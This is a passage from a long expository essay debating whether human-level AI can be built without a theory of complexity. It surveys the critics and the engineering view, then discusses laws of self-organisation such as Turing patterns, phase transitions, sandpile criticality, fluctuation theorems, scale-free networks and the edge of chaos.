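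Trained systems do fail in unfamiliar situations, but the lack of a guarantee that they will succeed does not mean they must fail. Children also learn from a limited and unrepresentative sample of the world, yet they handle situations they have never met. To prove impossibility, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no computable learning procedure can do the same. A reader's essay in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) suggests that their points work better against formal guarantees of safety than against building AI.

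### Complicated but not complex

Landgrebe and Smith think large language models do not weaken their argument. The 2025 edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* keeps the core argument, applies it to language models, and adds a chapter on the status of physics. They also discuss practical know-how, which they accuse AI researchers of ignoring. They consider a trained model complicated, because it amounts to an equation with billions of parameters, but not complex. It runs on a computer, its parameters are fixed, and it calculates a likely continuation of the text it receives. They therefore classify it as narrow AI, however many subjects its training covers.

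A language model is predictable in one sense. If its parameters are fixed and the program makes no random choices, the same input should give the same output, and a person with enough time could calculate it by hand. But that means running the model step by step, which is also how people found out what happens to the R pentomino in Conway's Game of Life. By contrast, the driver of a steam engine can judge its speed from the boiler pressure, without following each molecule of steam. Nobody can in general tell from a language model's parameters alone whether it will answer a new question correctly. A language model is therefore a complex system by Herbert Simon's definition.

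Landgrebe and Smith say that any one of seven properties, including chaos, is enough to make a system complex. The rule that replaces x with 4x(1 − x) is chaotic, and it fits on one line of a program. If the running program counts as complex, computers can run complex systems. If it doesn't count because it runs on a computer, then calling a language model "not complex" only means that it runs on a computer too.

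Jonathan Simon finds more of the properties in neural networks, especially during training. The parameters change, gradient descent can get stuck in one region instead of exploring every region, and a small difference can send it towards a different solution. Even after training, a language model processes a word differently depending on the words around it. These parallels are loose, and a network whose parameters no longer change resembles a living thing less than one in training. But whether networks have all seven properties matters only if intelligence requires them, and Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most that human intelligence has them.

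### Uses that nobody can list

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman reach a similar conclusion from biology in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). They start from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an agent's surroundings present. A screwdriver affords driving screws, but also opening a tin of paint, wedging a door or scratching a name on a wall. The list has no end, because new objects and purposes bring new uses, and nobody can deduce the next use from the earlier ones.

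Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman infer that algorithms cannot discover such uses, since an algorithm works within possibilities defined in advance. Organisms can, because they maintain themselves and so have goals of their own, which things can help or hinder. They conclude that algorithmic AI cannot achieve true AGI.

A program does not need a complete list of a screwdriver's uses, though Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman are right that nobody can write one. Gliders appear in Conway's Game of Life although its rules do not describe them, and a language model can suggest uses for a screwdriver that no engineer typed in. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could answer that the model only recombines what people have written and has no purpose of its own that a screwdriver would serve. But a machine could look for new ways to serve purposes that people give it. The objection about recombination needs a way to tell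 recombination from real novelty, and much human invention also consists of putting known things together.

Kauffman was once a leading seeker of the laws that the critics find missing. *At Home in the Universe* (1995) describes a search for laws of self-organisation and complexity, and argues that much of the order in living things arises spontaneously, with natural selection then acting on it. But in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012), Longo, Montévil and Kauffman deny that any laws determine the course of evolution. Physicists can write a law for a planet's orbit because they know beforehand which variables matter, but evolution keeps producing new variables. Fish control their buoyancy with a swim bladder, which on Kauffman's account evolved from a lung, and nobody who studied the early lung could have listed that future use. Once swim bladders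 existed, other organisms could come to live in them. The bladder made this possible but did not cause it, a relation the paper calls enablement.

If Landgrebe and Smith are right, no one will ever find laws that determine how living systems evolve. But then evolution produced the human brain through steps that no law fixed in advance, which undermines the idea that intelligence can come only from a design derived from laws. They would object that evolution is not engineering, because nobody planned the result. Machine learning falls between evolution and engineering, since engineers choose the goal and the method but not the parameters.

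## The case that AI can be built without a complete theory

People who take the engineering view think engineers can build human-level AI without laws from which to derive a mind. Most of them agree with the critics that the brain is a complex system and that nobody has such laws. Some would borrow the brain's main principles and leave out the biological detail, some would try many designs and keep what works, and some would set up a process that does the designing.

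### Borrowing principles

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) argues that engineers don't need to understand the brain completely, only well enough to use its basic principles on a computer, "without necessarily modelling the brain in any biologically realistic way."

Bostrom had reasons to think these principles might be few. The brain may use only two or three learning rules. The cortex also seems to start out as fairly general-purpose tissue. When researchers redirected visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. In Braille readers who lost their sight early in life, the visual cortex can take over some of the processing of touch. Both findings would be surprising if every region depended on its own elaborate inborn design. Humans also outstripped other apes in a short time by evolutionary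 standards, which left little time for specialised structure to evolve.

Bostrom's estimates of the brain's computing power show how much detail engineers might leave out. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 5,000 synapses each, and each synapse carries about 100 signals a second, of perhaps five bits each. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec started instead from the retina, which picks out edges, a task computers can already do. He scaled up the computing power this task takes to the whole brain and got 10¹⁴ operations a second, a thousand times less. But he could leave out the retina's detail only because researchers knew what the retina does, and Bostrom conceded that nobody knew enough about the cortex to simplify it in the same way.

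Bostrom made "a wild guess" that the necessary principles would be known in about fifteen years, by 2012, and thought this kind of AI would probably require further advances in neuroscience. He also wrote that backpropagation, the standard way of calculating the slopes for gradient descent, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well. Engineers later used it to train GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. For language models at least, Bostrom overestimated how much engineers would need to learn from the brain.

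Ray Kurzweil's version of the argument relies more on brain science. He expects engineers to study hundreds of brain regions and build programs that do the same jobs. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he says that these programs need not model every neuron, because an algorithm can stand in for a whole cluster. In a book passage reproduced in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, he adds that a brain region's function is often simpler than the neurons in it. Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen and Greaves, in their essay on the complexity brake, had cited only a 2001 essay of his and had not answered the arguments in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*.

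Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argues that people don't need even the principles, because they can scan a brain and run the resulting model without understanding how it thinks. This may be possible in principle, but it is difficult. Researchers mapped the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* 40 years ago and still haven't fully simulated the worm. Somebody also has to understand something about how neurons work to know which details a scan must capture.

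### Kurzweil's genome estimate

Kassan thought a program that simulates the brain would need a thousand trillion lines of code. Kurzweil's best-known reply to claims of this kind is that the brain's design cannot be so large, because it comes from the genome, which is small. The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, quotes a press report of the calculation, which Kurzweil presented in 2010:

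- The human genome has three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the total is six billion bits.
- At eight bits to a byte, that is 750 million bytes, which Kurzweil rounds up to 800 million.
- Much of the genome is repetitive. One sequence, called Alu, occurs hundreds of thousands of times. Storing such repeats only once, with a note of where they go, reduces the total to about 50 million bytes.
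- About half of this concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
- At 25 bytes a line, that amounts to a million lines of code.

The result is a fortieth of the size of the Windows program that Kassan used for comparison. Kurzweil's figures for the useful information in the genome vary, from 23 million bytes in the reply to Lanier to 30 to 100 million in the book. The last step also gives too few lines, because ordinary program code shrinks several times when compressed, and a fair conversion would give several million. Neither problem matters much to the argument, since even ten million lines would be far fewer than Kassan's figure.

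The same arithmetic shows that the genome cannot contain a list of the brain's connections. There are about 100 trillion of them, and identifying one target among 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits. A full list would therefore take about 460 trillion bytes, more than half a million times the size of the uncompressed genome. According to Kurzweil, the genome specifies processes that start with a lot of randomness and then organise themselves, and experience adds the rest.

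### Myers's objection

Myers calls the premise that the brain's design is in the genome "utterly false". In Myers's account, the genome supplies molecular tools and sets the conditions for their use. The brain takes shape as hundreds of billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings, and biologists understand only a tiny fraction of these interactions.

One of Myers's examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that plays a part in the brain. Myers says Kurzweil's method would reduce it to about 12 bytes. This is unfair, since removing repeats would hardly shrink a sequence that occurs once, and spelling out 184 amino acids of 20 kinds takes about 100 bytes. But Myers's main point does not depend on the number. Biologists discovered by experiment that RHEB helps control how cells grow and multiply by affecting other proteins, and they could not have worked this out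 from its sequence.

Myers correctly predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to enter an unknown protein's sequence into a computer and get a complete description of its functions. He also listed protein folding, the way a sequence determines a protein's shape, as an unsolved first step. AlphaFold now predicts many of these shapes. Its makers got past one of Myers's obstacles by training a network, without first working out a full theory of folding, the kind of understanding he thought was missing.

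Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to reconstruct the brain from the genome. The estimate was only meant to set an upper limit on the information in the brain before it interacts with its environment. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, answers that counting the transistors in a processor does not reveal how much information is in the operating systems and games that run on it. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, a commentary on the exchange, also objects that a brain is never free of its environment. The visual cortex, for example, needs visual input to develop properly, and the language areas need exposure to language.

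Kurzweil also points to repetition within the brain. He says one module occurs about ten billion times in the cerebellum, a region involved in skilled movement, and another occurs about a billion times in the cortex. Myers agrees that the cortex repeats similar elements in broad arrays, but says each neuron is still "as unique as a snowflake" and that the differences matter.

Biologists also question the idea that the genome contains a design. *The Genomic Code* (2024) explains that the genome differs from a blueprint, in which each part corresponds to a part of the finished product. Calling the genome a program can wrongly suggest that each of its elements corresponds to a step in development. The paper instead proposes that the genome contains a generative model, compact information from which development can produce a new member of the species.

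### What the estimate can still show

Kurzweil and Myers disagree partly because they use "complexity" in different senses. Kurzweil's argument is about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description. A deterministic process with no outside input can add very little to this, however intricate its result, as with the debris of the R pentomino. Myers's sense is closer to Herbert Simon's, the difficulty of inferring the whole from the parts, which a short starting recipe does not limit.

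*The DNA can give us an upper bound on the information needed*, an online comment on the dispute, sides with Kurzweil on this narrow point. It puts the specification for growing an embryonic AI's brain at well under seven billion bits, while allowing that the AI might then need 25 years and several hundred Wikipedias' worth of reading to get through graduate school. But the genome gives an upper limit only if one adds everything else that shapes the brain:

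description of a newborn's brain ≤ genome + egg cell + laws of chemistry + signals from outside + chance events

Some of these additions matter less than others. The laws of chemistry are the same for a brain and a kidney, so they contain no design for a mind. Recording the chance events would take an enormous amount of space, but only someone duplicating a particular brain would need the record. An engineer who wants a machine that works as well as a typical brain could set such details at random. Signals from outside are essential, but an AI can get them too, as training data. Nobody has measured how much the egg cell contributes.

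With these additions, the estimate is a good answer to Kassan. The inborn part of human intelligence is probably compact, and people don't have to specify each connection by hand. But a short recipe can be hard to find. There are 2 to the power of 200 million different files of 25 million bytes, and the estimate doesn't help engineers choose which one to write. It also doesn't measure the computing power needed to follow the recipe, which would be out of reach if engineers had to simulate an embryo molecule by molecule. So it does not answer Allen and Greaves, whose argument was about how long the discovery would take.

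### Search and experiment

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore drew an engineering conclusion from the critics' premises. In *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006), a set of mailing-list posts, he says that systems of many simple, adapting parts usually behave chaotically or get stuck, but some settle into regular behaviour that no mathematics seems able to derive from the rules for the parts. His example is the Game of Life, for which he thinks nobody will ever find equations that derive all the gliders and other regular forms from the rules.

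Loosemore directed the argument at colleagues who wanted to build minds out of formal reasoning. They wanted the whole machine to reason well by the standards of probability theory, so they designed its small parts to follow those standards. Loosemore thought this confused the behaviour of the whole with the mechanism of the parts. A few tidy pieces of knowledge might work together at first, he argued, but the system would gradually stop working once it had to learn for itself in a real environment. He compared this to covering a gently curved surface with flat tiles, which seem to fit if one looks at only a small area.

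Loosemore still believed that other approaches to building a general AI would work. In 2007 he proposed that AI should become an experimental science. Researchers would build many systems, systematically vary the rules governing their parts, and record how each system behaved as a whole. He warned that some necessary mechanisms might make no sense to anyone who looked at them, in which case researchers could not find them by reasoning from first principles.

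The critics assume that engineers must work backwards from the behaviour they want to the rules that produce it, which requires a law connecting the two. Loosemore agrees that there is no such law, but engineers can still search for the rules just by building systems, running them and seeing what they do.

Whether the search finishes in a reasonable time depends on how much each trial reveals. Suppose a searcher with no theory of a machine must find the one combination of its 100 switches that makes it work. If a trial shows only success or failure, the searcher may have to try 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, which is too many to test. If each trial instead shows how many switches are in the right position, this measure of partial success lets the searcher finish in 101 trials. The searcher tests the starting combination, then flips each switch in turn and flips it back if the number falls.

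The example is simpler than real problems, because each switch has the same effect whatever the others are doing. In a complex system the parts interact, so a change that helps now may block a greater improvement later. The search can then get stuck at a design that no small change improves, although much better ones exist. Lanier raised this worry, and Kurzweil agreed that it rules out setting up a huge evolutionary program and waiting for intelligence to appear. Loosemore feared that much of AI research was already stuck in this way, since it kept extending designs that had worked in narrow circumstances. His argument gives good reasons to experiment, but it doesn't show that the experiments will succeed. Their success depends on whether the search can reach good designs, which people can find out only by trying.

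Neural networks partly fit what Loosemore asked for, because researchers test designs by running them and people usually can't interpret a single parameter. But researchers made much of their progress by enlarging and adjusting designs that already worked on narrower tasks, an approach Loosemore expected to fail.

### Processes that can only be run

The scientist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls the obstacle Loosemore describes computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its outcome faster than by running it. In the Game of Life, a glider's path can be predicted without running every step, but nobody knows a short cut for predicting what the R pentomino will do.

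If intelligence involves irreducible processes, no theory can predict everything an intelligent system will do faster than running the system. Landgrebe and Smith would see this as a reason to give up on AGI. But a computer can still run an irreducible process. If people had a quick formula for an AI's answers, they would often have little use for the AI.

In 2024 Wolfram applied this idea to learning. He opens his essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* by saying that engineers have worked out an immense amount about how to build neural networks, but that "we still don't really know why neural nets 'work'". He therefore looked for the simplest systems that can learn. These are built from simple rules and are much simpler than neural networks, so everything that happens inside them can be drawn. According to the publisher's summary of the essay, they still learn, without any carefully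 engineered structure.

Wolfram's explanation is that even very simple rules produce a great variety of complicated behaviour. Training samples this variety and puts together pieces that happen to do the job, much as someone might build a wall from whatever stones are lying around. The finished system works, but there may be no tidy explanation of how, because nobody designed the pieces for their purpose.

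The toy models support the engineering view by showing that learning doesn't require an elaborate design. They are weaker evidence about human-level AI, since a toy system can learn without being able to learn everything people can. They also don't show that everything a large network does is irreducible. The Game of Life contains patterns that are easy to predict, such as gliders, as well as ones that are hard to predict, such as the R-pentomino. A trained network might likewise have regularities that let people predict some of what it does.

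### Evolution had no theory

Natural selection produced human brains without aims or mathematics, and this is the strongest evidence that intelligence can arise without a theory. Random changes occurred in living things, and over a very long time the ones that helped their bearers reproduce became more common. So a self-organising, intelligent system can arise without anyone knowing the laws of self-organisation.

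Training resembles evolution in that the engineers leave the details to the process. But evolution's success does not show that the engineers will succeed too. Evolution had far more material and billions of years, and organisms were tested by whether they survived in the real world, a process no laboratory could repeat.

Kurzweil answers Lanier on this point by arguing that evolution speeds up. The first steps took billions of years, the main body plans tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands. Technology then continued the process at a faster pace. This is not very convincing. People tend to pick out more milestones in the recent past than in the distant past, which makes almost any history seem to accelerate. Even if evolution did accelerate, engineers could not work out from that how many trials they need.

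A better answer is that engineers don't have to work the way evolution did. They can select for intelligence directly, whereas natural selection favoured it only when it helped an animal to reproduce. They can also start from human writing, which holds much of what people have learned since their brains evolved. And according to Kurzweil, electronic circuits are more than ten million times as fast as the connections between neurons.

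Engineers also get more information from each trial than evolution does. An animal's life yields roughly one result, the number of its surviving offspring, with no indication of which gene should change. Gradient descent uses a slope for every parameter, which measures how the error changes as that parameter changes. Measuring these slopes by changing one parameter at a time would have required running GPT-3 175 billion times for a single adjustment. Backpropagation works backwards from the error and calculates all the slopes at once, using about as much computation as a few runs. Evolution had no equivalent, so the age of life on Earth is a poor guide to how long engineers will take, although they may still take a long time.

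Another objection, which faster computers would not answer, is that people can ask how intelligence evolved only on a planet where it did. Even if it took extraordinary luck, and evolution failed on a billion other planets, everyone asking would live on a planet where it had succeeded. The human brain therefore proves that intelligence can arise without a theory, but it is little evidence of how often a blind process would produce it. Engineers can improve the odds by choosing the goal, the data and the kind of machine, but they need some knowledge to choose well.

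### How much theory the view concedes

Hardly anyone who holds the engineering view thinks engineers can succeed with no theory at all. Bostrom expected to need more neuroscience, and Kurzweil wants models of hundreds of brain regions. Loosemore's experiments would need guidance from psychology on which mechanisms to try and how to judge the results. Backpropagation applies calculus, and the people who train networks use statistics to check whether a network has generalised or only memorised its examples.

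The two sides therefore disagree about how much theory is needed and what it must cover. Engineers who train a network need to know how to improve it and how to tell that it has improved. They can know both without a theory of the finished network, just as the searcher with the 100 switches can find the right combination without knowing what any switch does. The critics think this will not be enough for human-level AI. To support that, they need a reason why measuring and improving should stop working before machines reach human level. The complexity of human intelligence is not such a reason, since people who take the engineering view already accept it.

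A complete theory might not be enough to build anything. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, and in an article for The Conversation, Bostrom describes it as code that would be a superintelligence if it had enough computing power. But it would need a physically impossible amount. He also says there that large amounts of hardware could partly substitute for mathematical insight, for example by running programs that imitate evolution.

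Bostrom would rather see AI developed from first principles, because that would force programmers to understand what they are doing, much as working out exam answers takes more understanding than copying a classmate's. He objects to brute force and to borrowing from the brain because either could succeed before anyone fully understood the result. Loosemore accepts a similar drawback. He writes that if working AI systems are complex in his sense, nobody can absolutely guarantee that they will be friendly to people, and the most anyone can look for is other signs that they are.

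## Which laws of complexity and self-organisation exist

Physicists and mathematicians have proved exact results about some self-organising systems, and experimenters have confirmed several of them. But nobody has the general theory that many researchers hoped for in the 1980s. Both sides of the argument so far have mostly assumed that science has no laws of complexity, which is only partly true.

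### The hope of universal laws

That hope centred on the Santa Fe Institute, which opened in 1984. According to *Complexity, Artificial Life, and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it was the first research institution to use the name "complexity". Its researchers simulated large numbers of simple interacting parts and looked for patterns that also appear in economies, ecosystems and immune systems. In a 1993 lecture, the computer scientist John Holland, one of the more modest members, said all such systems seemed to follow general principles. He thought these principles would point to solutions for problems as different as AIDS and trade imbalances.

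In *From Complexity to Perplexity*, the science journalist John Horgan (1995) quoted the lecture and collected doubts about it, several from people connected with the institute. Melanie Mitchell, a former student of Holland's, did not know what a unified theory would mean. The mathematical biologist Jack Cowan, who helped to found the institute, complained of a "reminiscence syndrome", in which researchers assume that a simulation is a good model of something in nature because it looks like it. Herbert Simon expected the idea of unification to fail. Researchers also did not agree on what complexity was, and the physicist Seth Lloyd had listed at least 31 definitions of it.

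Almost thirty years later, Horgan (2024) still held in *The Chaoplexity Delusion* that the field had produced memorable ideas but no new fundamental laws of nature. He was partly replying to the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who hopes new mathematics will reveal a law of how complexity arises.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel tried to set out universal laws of complexity in a 2001 book, but admitted in 2015 that the ones found so far were "just not all that law-like". In Goertzel's view, researchers have identified phenomena that recur in many systems, but they take a different form in each one because real systems also contain specialised parts.

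These judgements are about a general theory of all complex systems. Something much narrower could be enough for an engineer, such as a law that covers one useful class of systems and lets people choose the outcome in advance. Some of the candidate laws come close to that.

### Turing's patterns

In 1952 the mathematician Alan Turing published *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis*, which explains how a uniform mixture of chemicals can form stripes or spots without any outside guidance. In the simplest case, two substances with concentrations u and v react with each other and spread:

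rate of change of u = f(u, v) + Dᵤ∇²u

rate of change of v = g(u, v) + Dᵥ∇²v

Here f and g describe the reactions, Dᵤ and Dᵥ are the rates at which the substances diffuse, and ∇² compares the concentration at a point with the concentration around it. Diffusion alone evens out differences in concentration, but Turing found that it can create them when the substances also react.

Let u and v be small departures from the uniform mixture, with f = u − 2v and g = 2u − 3v. The activator, u, increases both substances, and the inhibitor, v, reduces both. Any disturbance dies away in a well-stirred tank, but in a still tank the uniform mixture becomes unstable if the inhibitor diffuses more than nine times as fast as the activator. Wherever there is a slight excess of activator, it produces more of both substances, but much of the inhibitor diffuses away and suppresses the activator further out. The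 equations also give the spacing between the peaks of the resulting pattern, which is about 11 units if Dᵤ is 1 and Dᵥ is just above 9.

Chemists first produced a Turing pattern in the laboratory in 1990, in a gel. Biologists have since found good evidence of similar mechanisms in the stripes of some fish and in the spacing of digits in mice. But a matching pattern does not prove that a Turing mechanism produced it. For example, a simple Turing model would give the wrong explanation for the stripes of gene activity in the fruit fly embryo, because separate stretches of the embryo's DNA switch on particular stripes.

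Turing's theory is, within its range, the kind of law the critics say is missing. Someone who knows the reactions can use it to calculate whether a pattern will appear and how wide the stripes will be, and can change the width by adjusting the chemicals.

### Phase transitions and universality

A phase transition is an abrupt change in a whole system, such as freezing. Some transitions obey remarkably general laws. As a magnet warms, its magnetisation M falls and disappears at a critical temperature, T꜀. Just below that temperature,

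M ∝ (T꜀ − T)^β

For magnets whose atoms can point only up or down along one axis, the exponent β is about 0.33. When a sealed container of liquid and its vapour warms towards the fluid's critical point, the difference in density between the two disappears with the same exponent. In both cases, bringing the temperature eight times closer to the critical value roughly halves the magnetisation or the density difference. Physicists call this universality, because systems with quite different parts share the same exponents.

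Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues (2015) write in *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* that many different microscopic interactions lead to the same collective behaviour. The renormalisation group, a method Kenneth Wilson developed in the 1970s, can explain why. It repeatedly replaces small blocks of a system with their averages and works out how the interactions change. At each step most of the details matter less, until little matters except the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the parts.

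This is probably the best example of a law of complexity, since it is quantitative, well tested and independent of the material. But it applies only near the transition, and its greatest successes concern systems in equilibrium, which a living brain is not. Physicists have extended the method to some systems out of equilibrium, but Watkins and colleagues say that no one has yet applied it successfully to plasmas, the hot electrically charged gases inside stars and fusion reactors.

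### The sandpile

A magnet becomes critical only if somebody sets the temperature precisely. In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed that some systems reach a critical state without any such tuning, which they called self-organised criticality. Their model is a grid on which each square holds a pile of sand grains. Dhar, in *Studying Self-Organized Criticality with Exactly Solved Models*, gives the rules:

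- Add one grain to a square chosen at random.
- If a square holds more than four grains, it topples and passes one grain to each of its four neighbours.
- Grains that cross the edge of the grid are lost.
- When no square holds more than four grains, add another.

In Dhar's example, a grain lands on the third square of the second row, which already holds four:

```
before      grain added   round 1     round 2     round 3
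4 2 4 3     4 2 4 3       4 2 5 3     4 3 1 5     4 3 2 1
2 3 4 4     2 3 5 4       2 4 1 5     2 4 3 1     2 4 3 2
4 1 2 2     4 1 2 2       4 1 3 2     4 1 3 3     4 1 3 3
3 1 3 4     3 1 3 4       3 1 3 4     3 1 3 4     3 1 3 4
```

The square with five grains topples, keeping one grain and raising two of its neighbours to five. Both neighbours topple in the next round and send grains to the corner square, which topples last. The avalanche has four topplings and drops four grains off the edge. After many more grains are added, avalanches of every size occur, from a single toppling to a collapse across the whole grid. Their sizes follow a power law, in which the frequency of an avalanche is proportional to its size raised to a fixed negative power.

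In this model, the final arrangement doesn't depend on the order in which the unstable squares topple. Large avalanches can't be negligible either, because the average number of topplings per grain grows with the grid. Every grain must eventually leave over the edge, and the average journey is longer on a larger grid. *Theory and Experiments for Disordered Elastic Manifolds, Depinning, Avalanches, and Sandpiles* (2021) notes that the arrangements that keep recurring correspond one to one with the ways of linking all the squares without a loop. Yet when Dhar wrote in 1999, nobody had determined the exponents of the avalanche sizes on a two-dimensional grid, even though all the rules and many exact facts about their consequences were known.

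Bak thought the model explained earthquakes, stock-market crashes, extinctions and brain waves, and told Horgan that work on complex systems would soon turn psychology into a hard science like particle physics. But the model doesn't describe ordinary sand very well. Sidney Nagel's group in Chicago found that a real pile tended to alternate between standing still and collapsing in large avalanches. Dhar explains that a pile of roughly round grains has two critical slopes. It steepens to the larger one, then a single big avalanche brings it down to the smaller. Long-grained rice fits the theory better, so the shape of the grains matters.

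*Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) points out that the model's critical state breaks down if there is even a small chance of losing sand inside the grid. Some physicists also object to the term "self-organised" because somebody has to add the grains very slowly, which is a kind of tuning. Dhar replies that slow driving is common in nature. For example, the stress that causes earthquakes builds up gradually and escapes in bursts.

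Watkins and colleagues defend the core claim that some systems tune themselves to a phase transition, but reject the bolder claims that this explains all fractals or all power laws. They say even the core claim lacks unquestioned evidence outside computer models, although research is moving towards it. Horgan compares power laws to the bell curve, which describes both intelligence scores and the brightness of galaxies. Few scientists infer that the two have a common cause, and a shared power law is no better evidence of one.

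### Criticality in the brain

Brains also have avalanches, in which one firing neuron sets off others. *Large-scale neuromorphic modeling of cortical networks on FPGA* gives the usual exponent for their sizes as about −1.5, so an avalanche ten times as large is about 32 times as rare. Avalanche size depends on the branching ratio, σ, which is the average number of neurons that one firing neuron triggers. In a simple model, the average avalanche involves 1/(1 − σ) neurons, which is 10 if σ is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. At σ = 1, the critical point, avalanches have no typical size. Above it, activity can grow as it does in an epileptic seizure.

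Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew proposed in 2025 that criticality is the brain's best state for computing, and WashU's *A unified theory of the mind* reports that they have a mathematical way to measure how close a brain is to it. However, when Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice for *Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality* (2026), they found several overlapping networks at different distances from the critical point. The networks linked to arousal were the closest.

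If Hengen and Shew are right, engineers would learn something useful about the conditions in which brains work well, but not how to build a brain. A network of randomly connected units can have a branching ratio of exactly 1 without being able to do anything intelligent.

### Work and heat far from equilibrium

A brain needs a constant supply of energy, and until the 1990s physicists had few exact laws for systems driven far from equilibrium. In 1997 Christopher Jarzynski found one:

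average of e^(−W/kT) = e^(−ΔF/kT)

W is the work that a single trial takes, for instance to pull a folded molecule open. T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and ΔF, the difference in free energy, is the work the same change would take if it happened infinitely slowly. Suppose half the pulls take no work and the other half take 2 kT. The average work is 1 kT, but Jarzynski's equation gives a ΔF of about 0.57 kT. Experimenters can therefore calculate an equilibrium property of the system from fast pulls that never let it settle.

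Two years later Gavin Crooks published a more detailed relation, from which Jarzynski's follows:

P(W, forwards) ÷ P(−W, backwards) = e^((W − ΔF)/kT)

The Crooks fluctuation theorem compares the chance that opening the molecule takes work W with the chance that closing it returns the same amount. If W is 3 kT above ΔF, opening the molecule is about 20 times as likely to take that much work as closing it is to return it. Researchers have tested both relations by stretching single molecules of RNA.

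The relations hold however violently the system is driven, provided it starts in equilibrium. But Jarzynski's average depends heavily on rare trials that take unusually little work, and in anything much larger than a molecule these trials are too rare to observe. The relations also apply to the work a change takes, so nobody can use them alone to predict what structure a driven system will form.

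### Power laws in networks

In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert offered a simple explanation for why some networks have a few hubs with very many links. If new members of a growing network tend to link to members that already have many links, the share of members with k links falls roughly as k⁻³. Members with ten times as many links are therefore about a thousand times as rare. Researchers soon reported power laws like this one, with various exponents, in the World Wide Web, the chemistry of cells and human society. Networks with this pattern were called scale-free, and the pattern began to look like a universal law.

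In *Scale-free networks are rare* (2019), Broido and Clauset tested whether real networks are scale-free, meaning that the number of links per node follows a power law. They collected 928 biological, technological, transport, social and information networks, and compared the fit of a power law with that of other long-tailed curves. Only 4% of the networks met their strictest criteria. For most, a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the number of links follows a bell curve, fitted as well or better. Social networks were at best weakly scale-free.

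Voitalov and colleagues objected in *Scale-free networks well done* (2019) that real networks can only approximate a power law, and that a looser mathematical definition admits many more of them. The objection is reasonable, but it weakens the claim to universality, because the number of networks the law covers then depends on how loosely people define it. Several other processes also produce power laws, so finding one doesn't show how a network grew.

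### The edge of chaos

The computer scientist Christopher Langton looked for a law about computation itself. Langton studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule, like the Game of Life. A table can express any such rule by listing every possible neighbourhood and the state to which it leads. Langton (1990), in *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, summed up a table in one number:

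λ = (Kᴺ − n) / Kᴺ

K is the number of states a cell can have, N is the number of cells in its neighbourhood, including itself, and n is the number of entries that lead to a chosen "quiescent" state, such as dead. When cells are either live or dead, λ is the share of entries that lead to a live cell.

In the Game of Life, a neighbourhood has nine cells with two states each, so the table has 2⁹ = 512 entries. The entries that lead to a live cell are:

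- A live cell with two live neighbours, which can occupy the eight surrounding positions in 28 ways.
- A live cell with three live neighbours, in 56 ways.
- An empty cell with three live neighbours, in another 56 ways.

These add up to 140, so λ is 140/512, or about 0.27.

Langton ran many automata with randomly chosen rules and gradually raised λ. In one series, with a line of four-state cells, all activity stopped after about two steps at λ = 0.05. The automaton took about 60 steps to settle into a repeating pattern at 0.40, and almost 1,000 at 0.45. Around 0.50 the settling time became arbitrarily long, and above that the cells' behaviour quickly began to look random. Langton argued that computation should be most likely at the boundary between frozen and chaotic systems, the edge of chaos, because a computer has to both store information and send it from place to place, and frozen systems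 cannot send it while chaotic ones scramble it. He suggested that life may have begun at this boundary.

In 1988 Norman Packard reported evidence that evolution favours this boundary. He used a genetic algorithm to evolve automata that could determine whether a row of cells contained more 1s than 0s. Such an algorithm keeps the best candidates in a population and mixes and mutates them to produce new ones. The task is hard because each cell updates using only its own state and those of three neighbours on either side, while the answer depends on the whole row. The successful rules clustered around λ values of 0.23 and 0.83, near the two transitions Packard had found between order and chaos.

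Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, tried to confirm this. In each of 30 runs, they evolved a population of 100 rules for 100 generations, testing every rule in each generation on 300 starting patterns. Their rules gathered around 0.43 and 0.57 instead. Only five of the 3,000 final rules were in the ranges near the transitions, compared with about two-thirds of Packard's.

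One explanation is that the task treats 0s and 1s alike, so a good rule should too. A rule whose table favours 0s will sometimes remove 1s from a row in which they are the majority and give the wrong answer. Good rules therefore need a λ close to one half. A rule that three mathematicians designed by hand has a λ of exactly one half and scored about 0.98 out of 1, while no evolved rule scored above 0.95. On average, rules with that λ behave chaotically, but this one does not. Mitchell and colleagues suspected that Packard's result came from details of the genetic algorithm, such as a higher mutation rate.

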